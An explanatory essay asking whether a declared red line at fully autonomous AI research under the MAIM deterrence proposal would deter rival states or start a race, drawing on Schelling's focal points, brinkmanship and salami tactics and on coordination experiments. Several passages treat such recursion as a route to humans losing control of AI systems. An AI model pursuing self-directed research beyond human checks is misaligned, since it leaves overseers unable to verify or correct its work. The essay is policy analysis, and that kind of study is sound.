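# Whether naming an AI red line turns it into a finish line for rival states

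## The proposed red line and two predictions about it

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence between great powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to win dominance through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and this expectation is meant to deter it from trying. The acronym plays on MAD, the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

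Hendrycks thinks the most credible route to superintelligence is what he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. A government that wanted to practise MAIM could publicly announce that it would not tolerate this. The announcement might deter its rivals, or it might tell them exactly how far they have to get before nobody can stop them. Which is likelier depends on how states respond to threats.

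### The vocabulary of deterrence

To deter someone is to dissuade them from an act by attaching a penalty to it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates this with Taiwan. The United States tries to dissuade China from invading the island by raising the prospect of military intervention and severe economic damage, and hopes Beijing will judge that the harm would outweigh any gain. Beijing has to believe that Washington is able to act and would do so despite the harm to itself.

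A red line is an act that a state says or implies will bring a damaging response. In this case the red line is the invasion, and Washington has implied, rather than said, that it would bring such a response. Its policy is strategic ambiguity, which means being deliberately vague about where a line lies or what will follow if someone crosses it.

Every red line carries a threat to punish those who cross it and a promise to leave others alone. The promise is called assurance. For example, a landowner whose sign threatens to prosecute trespassers also implies that he will leave walkers alone if they stay on the public path. Without that assurance the threat has little force, because a walker who expects to be prosecuted either way may as well take the short cut.

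A good lock deters a bicycle thief by denial, because he expects to fail, and the threat of prison deters him by punishment, because he expects to regret the theft even if it succeeds. Between states, MIRI's example of denial is arming an ally so that an attack on it would probably fail, and its example of punishment is threatening economic sanctions. Strategists often consider denial more stable, provided the other side believes in it, because it tends to provoke less escalation.

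Deterrence works on people who have not yet acted, so a fait accompli is a serious problem for it. A fait accompli is a gain made so quickly or quietly that the other side must either accept it or go to great lengths to reverse it. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, its government bet that Britain would accept the loss rather than send a fleet to the South Atlantic. Britain sent the fleet and won the islands back.

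### Why a rival's superintelligence would invite sabotage

Hendrycks defines superintelligence as a system vastly better than the world's experts at virtually every intellectual task, including weapons research and AI research, in a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the case for fearing such a system in a rival's hands. A state that keeps control of the system can undermine its rivals' security, and one that loses control of it endangers everybody. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project even if they don't know which will happen.

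The first half of the dilemma depends largely on nuclear weapons. A nuclear power feels safe from attack because enough of its arsenal would survive a first strike to retaliate. Hendrycks told Frazier that AI could remove this safety by making it possible to find hidden submarines, or by designing a missile defence able to stop the surviving missiles. Nobody knows whether either is possible. But a government that relies on its submarines would have to risk its survival on the assumption that they are not, and Hendrycks doubts that any government would take that risk.

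In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the argument from both sides' preferences, assuming that the United States leads. If superintelligence brings domination, China would rather risk a war than let the United States have it alone. The United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China, so both hold back. Wildeford and Delaney, who were among several critics to reply to the original paper in 2025, do not think events would go this way.

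The rivals also need to be able to do the damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to hide underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the best chips depend on fragile supply chains. Protecting all this would take years and slow the project down.

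The paper arranges responses on an escalation ladder, from covert, narrowly aimed interference, through open attacks on the AI project, to wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI. As MIRI explains, starting low gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder steps are enough. The paper also recommends placing data centres away from cities, so that attacks on them do not harm the population.

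Most of the ladder is deterrence by denial, since the sabotage is meant to make the project fail. It becomes punishment only towards the top, where the targets have nothing to do with AI. The focus on denial makes MAIM rather different from its nuclear namesake, MAD, under which a state promises to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that under MAIM a state disrupts a project it perceives as an imminent threat, rather than retaliating. The sabotage has to come before the rival has a superintelligence it can protect, because after that it can no longer make the project fail.

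Wildeford and Delaney found it hard to tell whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. It seems to be some of each. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay for TIME in the week of the paper's release, Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted that MAIM would become the default regime as nations became aware of the possibility, and they urged the United States to prepare for it. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought in these terms.

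### What counts as a recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the paper's definition of an intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D." A company whose engineers let an AI system write most of their code is doing assisted research, however fast the code is written, because the work is not *fully* autonomous. In a recursion, many AI systems design the next generation without human researchers, that generation designs the one after it, and so on. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues still knew of no disclosed system that set its own research agenda or designed its own successors (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026).

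The paper gives the example of a developer with an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. If the developer made 10,000 copies, they would do the work of a million researchers (Hendrycks guessed in the interview that OpenAI had about 200). Progress would not speed up in the same proportion, because the copies would still have to share the available computers and wait for experiments to finish. The paper therefore uses a much lower figure, a tenfold speed-up overall, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

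A speed-up of this size could make even a small lag dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, a gap that either side could tolerate. But if the leader began a recursion and ran ten times faster, it would make five years' worth of progress at the old rate in the six months the follower needed to reach the point where the recursion started. The follower could then start its own recursion, but it might already face weapons it could not counter.

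Recursion is dangerous for the same reason it is attractive. People who have handed the research over to AI can no longer check each step, and the paper lists recursion among the ways humans could lose control of AI. Hendrycks told Frazier that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he described as the three most cited AI researchers, all think this could happen.

### A line that nobody has announced

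*Superintelligence Strategy* describes recursion as a danger and a temptation, and says that states should begin to spell out which AI projects they would find intolerable. It does not fix a precise trigger, though the debate of 2025 could give the impression that it drew a red line at recursion. When MIRI looked for a trigger in April 2025, it found only the broad category of "destabilizing AI projects" and an appendix list of critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. These would not all provoke sabotage. Hendrycks thinks that superpowers would sooner cooperate to keep virology skills away from terrorists, who threaten them all.

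The TIME essay is no more exact. Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the United States "must make clear" that destabilizing projects, "especially those aiming for superintelligence," will provoke retaliation. An aim is hard to use as a red line because a government can deny having it.

Recursion was called a red line only later. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks called a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research "an example red line", and added that it would likely take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. He did not say how much human direction would keep a project on the permitted side, or which rung of the ladder a crossing would trigger. When he and Khoja defended the proposal in September 2025, they described recursion as a specific activity worth deterring, and argued that deterrence can work without precise lines fixed in advance.

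As for governments, no public statement that names recursion as a trigger for sabotage has come to light. What American and Chinese officials may have told each other in private is another matter. Several public statements of 2026 come near the subject:

- On 21 September the presidents and prime ministers behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, asked UN members to explore a new institution that would, among other things, convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the statement does not specify the thresholds or bind anyone, and neither the United States nor China signed it.
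- Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, as Brakel (2026) recounts in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Recursive self-improvement is a wider term than recursion, and often covers AI that merely contributes to its own improvement.
- Late in the year the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI systems. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports his call for an international agreement. He threatened nobody.

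None of these is a red line, because none includes a threat of a damaging response if the line is crossed. The effect of an announced recursion line on rivals is therefore hypothetical. Such a line would exist only if Washington, Beijing or both declared that they would respond to the start of a recursion with sabotage.

### Two predictions

According to the finish-line argument, announcing the red line would increase a rival's incentive to cross it fast, because the rival would learn which step the other side considers decisive and where the period of exposure ends. A state can hope to present its rival with a fait accompli if it believes its crossing time is shorter than the rival's response time. The crossing time runs from the start of the recursion until sabotage can no longer undo the gain, and the response time is how long the rival needs to detect the crossing, decide to act and disrupt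 it. Such a state would do everything the line permits, conceal or protect its preparations, and then cross at full speed. Its rival would fear being second and prepare to do the same. On this view, the governments that named the line to prevent a recursion would have helped to start a race towards one.

The focal-line argument is that the announcement would help rivals stop short of the line. Two governments that fear each other's superintelligence may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and sabotage, yet fail to achieve it because neither knows where the other expects it to stop. They need a focal point, an outcome on which parties converge because each expects the other to find it conspicuous. The removal of human researchers from AI research is a candidate because it is a difference in kind, while most of the alternatives are differences of degree. Once a government has publicly declared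 the line, each side knows where it is and knows that the other knows. Leaders can instruct their own companies accordingly. States would have an assurance that research with humans in charge could continue undisturbed, and a state that crossed the line anyway could hardly claim a misunderstanding. On this view, both sides would slow down as they approached the line, each checking that the other did the same.

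## 1960: Schelling on why some lines are easier to keep than others

The central idea of the focal-line argument comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, which the American economist Thomas Schelling published in 1960. In one chapter, Schelling asks how enemies who cannot negotiate, or would not believe each other if they did, can still keep a war within limits. In the later edition, Schelling (1980) leads up to this question with a friendlier problem, in which a man and his wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed on where to meet.

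If a husband loses his wife in a store, asking where she would go does not help him, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, and that depends on where he expects her to go. They need a focal point, and the lost-and-found desk might do if the store has only one.

### Meeting without talking

Schelling put puzzles of this kind to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. When two people could win a prize by naming the same side of a coin, 36 respondents chose heads and 6 chose tails. When respondents had to divide $100 into two piles the same way as a partner, 36 out of 41 made the piles equal. When they had to meet someone in New York City without knowing where or when, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

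People can't coordinate by reasoning alone. When respondents had to write the same positive number as each other, two-fifths of them wrote 1, which stands out because counting starts there. But people have to notice such a feature before they can reason from it, and Schelling remarked that poets might be better at these games than logicians. A conspicuous feature is also of little use if there are several like it. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones.

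Different people find different things obvious. Many of the people who chose Grand Central were students at Yale, where Schelling taught in the 1950s. He told the Richmond Fed that most New England students then went to single-sex colleges, so couples met in New York, and all the trains went to Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer. Similarly, a line that is obvious to one generation or government can mean nothing to another.

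Enemies, unlike the couple in the store, want different things, so Schelling changed the coin game. If both players said heads, one got $3 and the other $2. If both said tails, the prizes were swapped. If their answers differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of the 22 players who stood to gain more from heads chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain less. Most of the second group accepted the smaller prize because they thought the other player would expect them to. Schelling concluded that the need to agree overrides disagreement over terms.

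His figures are less encouraging when converted into how often two players would have matched. A random pair from his sample would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time with equal prizes and 58 per cent with unequal ones. Tossing coins would have produced a match 50 per cent of the time.

### Bargaining without negotiating

Tacit bargaining is bargaining in which the parties communicate badly or not at all. To study it, Schelling gave each respondent a map and asked him to command one of two armies. Each commander wanted as much land as possible, but neither wanted a battle, and each had to order his troops to a line without knowing what the other had ordered. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the armies would fight. On one side, 14 of 22 commanders drew their line along the river on the map, and 14 on the other side did the same. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines,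 and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opposing commanders among them matched.

The map had several roads but only one river. Because the armies couldn't argue about fairness, it didn't matter that the river might leave one of them with the better land. Even so, only about two pairs in five would have avoided a battle.

The armies that fought each other in Europe in the Second World War had poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Schelling regarded this as a largely tacit agreement, and he asked whether they could have settled on anything milder than a complete ban, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and how much gas it allowed and where, whereas a complete ban required no guessing. A wrong guess might have ended the chance of any limit at all.

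Borders and coastlines work in a similar way. In the Korean War the 38th parallel became the focus of a stalemate, and Schelling thought the main alternative was the narrow "waist" of the peninsula. An army could advance or fall back to the waist without giving the impression that it meant to keep going. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) described another rule of that war. American aircraft did not bomb airfields in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombers flew from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets to keep to the rule.

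The type of involvement can also set a clear limit. The United States gave the French in Indochina equipment but no troops. It could have added air support and still made clear that it would go no further, but Schelling doubted that it could have sent a few soldiers and persuaded anyone that no more would follow.

### What makes a line hold

Both sides have to find the line conspicuous, because neither can rely on a limit that the other may not have noticed. The line also has to differ in kind from what lies beside it. Schelling observed that hagglers find it hard to stand firm at a point that differs from its neighbours only by degree. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can stand firm there, because if asked why he stopped he can at least reply, "If not here, where?" If he comes down to 49, he has no such answer, and the other side will assume that he is going to keep conceding.

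It is just as important that no equally obvious stopping place lies a little further on. If Western troops crossed the Soviet border and advanced one mile, they might gain nothing of value. But there is no second line inside the border where everybody would expect them to halt, so if Moscow let the mile go, it would concede that the rest of its territory was open to similar advances. Moscow therefore has a strong reason to retaliate for even a small trespass, which gives the West a strong reason to believe that it would. If there were a series of similar lines behind the first, the defender could always fall back to the next one, and an attacker could use salami tactics, taking a small slice of territory at a time.

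Such a line gets its force from what people expect, and Schelling was explicit that it doesn't come from law or physics. A government treats a one-mile trespass as a different sort of war because both sides have come to expect that, and because they don't know what other limit they could find if this one failed.

A party can also create a focal point by speaking first. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to choose the same one of five letters, and each knew only what the letters were worth to himself. One player proposed R, his own best letter, before the organiser cut off communication. For the other player, R was worth $2 and the best letter $5. Yet 8 out of 9 people in that position chose R, since it was the only letter anyone had mentioned. Schelling thought that a proposal might keep its influence even if the other player refused it, because by refusing he shows that he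 heard it. A rival proposal could remove that influence by making it unclear which of the two to follow.

One government could therefore give both sides a limit just by announcing it. But the other side may prefer no limits. Schelling noted that Washington would be more willing to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if it was confident the war would stay limited. Moscow therefore had a reason to refuse to discuss limits, so that Washington would not feel safe enough to use them.

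### Nuclear weapons as a class apart

By 1960 the United States had nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some people argued that these were just another kind of artillery. In an appendix to the book, Schelling accepted much of this as a description of what the weapons did, but thought it left out how wars stay limited. The Soviet border with Iran matters even though the ground a hundred miles north of it is little different from the ground a hundred miles south.

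Schelling suggested a test in which several people separately write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize if they all write the same thing. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, or who is allowed to fire first. He predicted that people would match only on simple, all-or-nothing rules, and that those who proposed anything more elaborate would match with few others or none. He gave no results. The reasoning is that once engineers can build a bomb of almost any size, no size is a natural place to stop, so the plausible limit is between using some nuclear weapons and using none.

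Schelling also thought that governments could strengthen or weaken this line. Suspending nuclear tests, or even talking at length about doing so, would mark nuclear explosives as special, while using "nuclear dynamite" to move earth for construction projects would make them seem ordinary. A single use of nuclear weapons in a limited war might discredit the line for good, because nobody could count on it in the next war.

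When Schelling gave his Nobel lecture in 2005, no government had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though some had wanted to be free to do so. He recounts that John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council in 1953 that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. In 1955 Eisenhower said in public that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

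Schelling considered this an exhortation more than a policy, and it did not succeed. Unlike a treaty, a tacit convention depends on what other people believe, so a government cannot end it by declaring it over. By 1964 President Johnson was insisting that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and he pointed to 19 years in which no nation had used one, a record that grew each year and that the first user would end.

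Defenders of the line sometimes objected most strongly to the mildest weapons. The neutron bomb kills by radiation at distances where its blast does comparatively little damage, so commanders might have felt free to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons. Its opponents objected that this would blur what strategists called the firebreak between nuclear and conventional war. Schelling recalled that in the 1970s arms controllers dismissed without argument a plan to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground.

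The Soviet Union respected the line, although it denied that the line existed. Throughout the 1960s it officially held that a war in Europe was bound to become nuclear, yet it spent large sums on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling called this arms control, even though neither side acknowledged it. The Soviet Union later lost a war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, and Schelling never heard anyone discuss whether it might use them.

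It is hard to say how much of this restraint the line itself explains. Fear of retaliation may be enough to restrain two nuclear powers. Schelling's better evidence comes from wars against opponents who had no nuclear weapons, but luck played a part in those wars. In 1950 American and South Korean troops were trapped around the port of Pusan, and the landing at Inchon relieved them before President Truman had to decide what to do if they were about to lose. Schelling did not recall anyone in Washington worrying much at the time about spoiling a future tradition. He also admitted that nobody knows whether the tradition would have recovered from a breach.

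The temptation to use nuclear weapons was also limited. An American president who used a small one in Korea or Vietnam might have won a battle, perhaps even the war, but he would not have given his country an advantage that no rival could ever overcome.

### Focal points in the laboratory

Economists have since run Schelling's games as controlled experiments. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied pure coordination games, in which players earn the same whichever answer they agree on. In one game, players had to name the same number. Schelling had explained the popularity of 1 by reasoning that people who merely pick a number may well pick a favourite, but people who want to match a partner do better to look for one that stands out to everybody. The results supported his explanation. According to Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental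 Bargaining Games*, researchers have widely replicated this kind of finding.

Two years earlier the same team had studied a game with two obvious answers. Two players received four cards each from a pack of four aces and four twos, and they could share £10 if they pooled the four aces. Each wrote down a claim, and if the claims came to more than £10, both got nothing. An equal split is one obvious answer, but a player who contributes three of the aces might consider claiming three-quarters.

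When each player held two aces, both ideas led to the same division, and Isoni and colleagues report that 95 per cent of players claimed £5. When the aces fell three to one, only about half did. A third of the players with one ace asked for £2.50. Of those with three aces, 12 per cent asked for £7.50 and 24 per cent for £6. A player who asks for £6 gets nothing if the other asks for £5, so a second plausible rule was enough to make some pairs fail to coordinate.

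Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) raised a more serious challenge in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, where they asked what happens to a focal point when the players' prizes are slightly unequal. In one of their games, described in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points Is Limited"*, subjects had to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, and that they would win money if they chose the same one. One was the Sears Tower, then the tallest building in the city.

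Crawford and colleagues found that when the prizes were equal, 90 per cent of 60 subjects chose the Sears Tower, which gives two random players an 82 per cent chance of meeting. In the unequal version, one player would get $101 and the other $100 if they met at the Sears Tower, and the reverse if they met at the other building. Only 60 per cent of 99 subjects chose the Sears Tower in this version. At that rate two random players would meet about 52 per cent of the time, so a one-dollar difference in prizes almost eliminated the landmark's advantage over tossing a coin.

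Crawford and colleagues also had subjects choose between options labelled X and Y. X was the conspicuous one, simply because it comes first. Again the players won only if they matched, and in the unequal games X paid more to one of them and Y paid more to the other. Isoni and colleagues give these figures:

| Prizes for a pair that matches | Players who chose X | Chance that a random pair matches |
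|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

The smallest difference in pay reduced coordination the most. At $5.10, players who earned more from X chose it less often than players who earned less from it, as if each were giving way to the other. At $6 and $10, most players chose the option that paid them more, which also led to mismatches.

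Game theory gives a benchmark for how often players who ignore labels will match. If the larger prize is L and the smaller is S, and each player chooses his own favourite with probability L/(L + S), the other does equally well with either option, so neither has a reason to change. The pair then matches with probability 2LS/(L + S)², which is 44 per cent for prizes of $10 and $5 and just under 50 per cent for $6 and $5. The subjects matched about that often, so the label gave them almost no help.

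Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether stakes affect coordination by running such games with payoffs from a tenth of the usual size to three times as much. Higher stakes brought more players together on the conspicuous option when the prizes were equal, but made no difference when the prizes were unequal. This is only a mild test of whether generals would take more care than students playing for $5, since even the largest payoffs were far smaller than the stakes of a war. Still, the results give no sign that having more to lose is enough by itself to make people coordinate better.

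These experiments are a hard test of focal points in one respect. A player who rejects X has an equally clear alternative in Y, so the question "If not here, where?" is easy to answer. Schelling's map had no alternative as clear as the river.

The players also could not talk to each other, and an announcement can make a great difference. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which one outcome gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and another outcome gave the reverse. Without communication, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send a message saying what she would do, they reached it 96 per cent of the time, even though nothing bound her to keep her word and the second player got only a third as many points.

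But the second player in that experiment could do no better than go along. In all these matching games, a player who doesn't match his partner's choice makes them both lose, so nobody can profit from a surprise. A side that gains by crossing a line is in a different position, because it would most like its rival to stop while it keeps going. Suppose one of Schelling's two commanders could cross the river at night and seize the far bank before the other could respond. He would welcome the news that the other army planned to halt at the river, because he would then know where to find it.

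## 1960 to 1966: Schelling on uncertain threats and ways around a commitment

An adversary who would gain by attacking will hold back only if it fears the consequences, and during the Cold War the United States wanted Moscow to have that fear. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* explain that the Soviet army was much stronger than NATO's conventional forces, so a general war over Western Europe would almost certainly have led the Americans to use nuclear weapons. Washington could threaten to use them, but because the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind, Moscow might doubt that any president would carry out the threat.

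Schelling thought a threat could work even if nobody would choose to carry it out. He explained why in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", and returned to the idea in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

### Threats that nobody would choose to carry out

Schelling argued that, as a rule, a threatener should say that he will act, because saying he "may" act shows that he still has a choice. If acting would hurt both sides, his opponent can guess that he won't. The exception is a threat whose outcome the threatener doesn't fully control. Suppose a man in a rowing boat tells his companion that he will tip it over and drown them both unless the companion rows. The companion won't believe him. But if the man rocks the boat so hard that it might tip over whether he wants it to or not, the companion has a good reason to row.

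Governments can slide into war in much the same way. Somebody may panic, believe a false alarm or exceed his authority. Even a calm government's decisions in a crisis depend on who is in the room and which studies the staff have finished. Schelling thought accidents were more likely when forces were on alert and each side feared the other would strike first. A Soviet leader who started a crisis would therefore raise the risk of nuclear war, even if he was certain no American president would choose one.

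Brinkmanship is the deliberate creation of such a risk. Schelling pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, with footing so uneven that nobody can tell how likely he is to slip. People usually picture a cliff edge instead, where a man can stand safely and decide whether to jump. On Schelling's slope, a man can frighten someone roped to him without meaning to jump, because he might slip.

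In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the 1966 book, Schelling asked what 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army. He answered that they could die, and in a way that would force Washington to respond. Nobody had specified what would happen next. The Americans might try to push the intruders back, or to reconquer the city if they lost it, but at some point the war would no longer be only about Berlin.

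A line can therefore be clear even if the consequences of crossing it are uncertain. A Soviet general could see exactly where West Berlin began, but neither he nor the Americans could predict how a battle for it would end.

A government cannot create this kind of risk just by talking about it. Schelling remarked that it can't announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, which exposes it to the danger too. In another of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat can work if the chance of a crash rises gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would never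 dare to reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it.

A red line with complete safety on one side and certain war on the other has the same weakness. Schelling preferred to think of the American forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of an explosion would rise as the enemy moved from wire to wire.

In the third chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling made the point with a variant of chess. If one player's knight and the other player's queen are both across the centre line, both players suffer a disaster worse than losing. When the disaster is automatic, whoever crosses first is safe, because the other player won't follow. He then changed the rule so that the referee rolls a die while both pieces are across, and the disaster happens only on a one. Now the second player may cross as well, and the first has to consider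 going back. So an automatic penalty can favour whoever moves first, if the other side would have to trigger it.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

People who want to keep an enemy guessing may have any of three uncertainties in mind.

The enemy may not know where the line is. In the 1950s the Chinese Nationalists on Formosa, now usually called Taiwan, also held Quemoy, a small island close to the mainland. Eisenhower and Dulles announced that their response to an attack on Quemoy would depend on whether they saw it as part of an assault on Formosa, so the Communist government in Beijing could not be sure whether a raid on Quemoy would cross the American line.

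The enemy may also know where the line is but not whether anyone will respond. In 1954 Dulles proposed that Washington not reveal whether, when, where or how it would respond to aggression. Schelling thought this could look like a bluff. If a response would hurt both sides and Washington remained free not to respond, Moscow could guess that it wouldn't, particularly if the aggression came in moderate steps.

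Finally, neither side may know whether it could keep events under control after someone crossed the line. Schelling's threat depends on this uncertainty. A government can say exactly what it forbids, and place its troops so that it is bound to become involved, and still not know whether the clash would turn into a general war.

Schelling's mechanism therefore gives no reason to leave the line itself vague. In 1966 he argued that an opponent will expect a threatener to use any loophole in his own commitment. The Western powers were firmly committed to West Berlin but only loosely to the city as a whole. When East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall in 1961, they could decide that nothing obliged them to knock it down, and Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this.

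A risk that nobody controls also keeps its force better than a promise to retaliate. If a government says it will certainly respond and then does nothing, other governments will doubt its next threat. But a rival who risks war and avoids it learns much less. Schelling compared him to a man who survives one round of Russian roulette and has no reason to conclude that the game is safe.

### How much risk is enough

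Suppose a rival gains 2 from each step forward, and each step carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in which it would lose 50. The expected loss from a step is 2.5, which is more than the gain, so the rival stops. If the chance of disaster is only 3 per cent, the expected loss is 1.5 and the rival goes on. The rival does not have to believe in either case that anyone would choose the disaster.

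At a 5 per cent risk per step, the chance of disaster over eight steps is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. Even at 3 per cent, where each step seems worth taking on its own, eight steps carry a 22 per cent risk. But a rival that could take the whole gain of 16 in one step would face the danger only once. At 5 per cent, it would weigh that gain against an expected loss of 2.5 and go ahead. A risk that arises at each step is therefore a poor deterrent to taking the whole gain at once, unless one large step is much more dangerous than a small one.

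Schelling also worked out how large the risk has to be. Let the rival's payoff be 0 if it complies, 1 if it defies the threat and gets away with it, and −X if disaster follows. It will comply if the probability of disaster is greater than 1/(1 + X). In the example above, the loss from disaster is 25 times the gain from a step, so X is 25 and the threshold is 1/26, or just under 4 per cent.

Even a threat of certain disaster can fail, because the rival may not have understood it or may be unable to stop its own troops. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 10 per cent, and the threatener values deterring the rival at 1 and the disaster at −50. Threatening certain disaster then has an expected value of 0.9 − (0.1 × 50), or −4.1, which is much worse than making no threat. Threatening a one-in-twenty chance of disaster has an expected value of 0.9 − (0.1 × 0.05 × 50), or 0.65. The smaller threat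 deters just as well, because one in twenty is above the rival's threshold.

The political scientist Robert Powell later modelled brinkmanship as a formal game in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In outline, two states take turns, and a state that does not want to back down can raise the risk of disaster. A state's resolve is the highest risk it would run to prevail. If W is its payoff from winning, B from backing down and D from disaster, its resolve is (W − B)/(W − D). Schelling's threshold is the same ratio with W = 1, B = 0 and D = −X.

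In the model, if both states knew each other's resolve, the less resolute one would give way at once. They escalate because they are unsure of each other's resolve, and each increase in risk is a dangerous way to learn more about it. The more resolute state doesn't always win, because it may overestimate its opponent's resolve and back down first.

Powell's ratio suggests that a line is less likely to deter a state when it protects something enormously valuable. A state that expects to dominate if it crosses the line and to be subjugated if it holds back has a very high W and a very low B, so it may accept a risk of disaster that would have stopped it from seizing an island.

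### Ways around a commitment

Schelling was sure that a child had invented salami tactics. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. He then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Next he wades, no deeper at first, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

A government can do the same with a border or a truce. It makes a small trespass that it can blame on an accident or a disobedient officer, and if nobody objects, it treats the trespass as a precedent and tries a larger one. A sharp line makes this harder, because it is plain when someone has crossed it. But nobody starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander over a frontier, so even when the line is exact, a small enough trespass brings no response.

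One remedy is to make the threat as divisible as the offence. In an earlier chapter of the 1960 book, *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling warned against defining aggression by a critical amount when the harm comes from a series of steps. A donor will struggle to convince anyone that it would end all aid over one misuse of funds, but it can cut aid a little for each misuse. Similarly, a man who wants to kick a dog should suffer a modest punishment for every step he takes towards it. Schelling's other remedy, in the 1966 book, was to overreact now and then. If a government can't set a reliable trip wire everywhere, a few booby traps placed at random may make trespassers more careful.

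This advice applies to acts that are a matter of degree, so it need not conflict with Schelling's preference for lines that differ in kind from whatever lies beside them. A line at recursion involves differences of both kind and degree. Removing the last human researcher would be a single, distinct event, but AI systems could take over the research gradually, and a government could keep a few people nominally in charge.

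Schelling also thought that a threat has to be tied to acts that both sides can see, even if those acts are harmless. The police may have to penalise carrying weapons because they can't observe the intention to use them. A recursion would happen inside a data centre, so by the same reasoning a government might have to threaten a response to some visible preparation for it.

#### Acting before the threat can work

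A fait accompli depends on speed, unlike salami tactics, which are slow. Schelling wrote that the best defence for someone who expects a threat is to carry out the act before the other side makes the threat, because then nothing remains to deter. If he can't finish in time, he can hurry through a first stage that commits him to the rest. For example, an invader might land a small force that is too weak to win but can't be withdrawn without humiliation. He could then prepare the main force without worrying about threats meant only to deter him.

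If a government announces its line early, its rival cannot act before the threat is made. But the government must still want to respond after the rival crosses the line, when punishment would hurt both sides and could no longer prevent the act. Both would then look for a way out, and the rival may have counted on this from the start. Schelling therefore wanted threats to leave as little room as possible for judgement when the time came to carry them out.

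A defender can sometimes recover from a failed threat. If an invasion takes weeks, he can resist and show the invader that his losses will be greater than he expected. But Schelling observed that the defender has no second chance if the forbidden act happens once and can't be reversed.

Once a rival has crossed the line, the defender also has the harder job of making it do something, such as withdraw. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for this. A driver can deter traffic by parking across a road and waiting. To make a parked car move by threatening to hit it, he has to drive at it so fast that only the other driver can prevent a collision. He also has to set a deadline, because otherwise the other driver can keep waiting.

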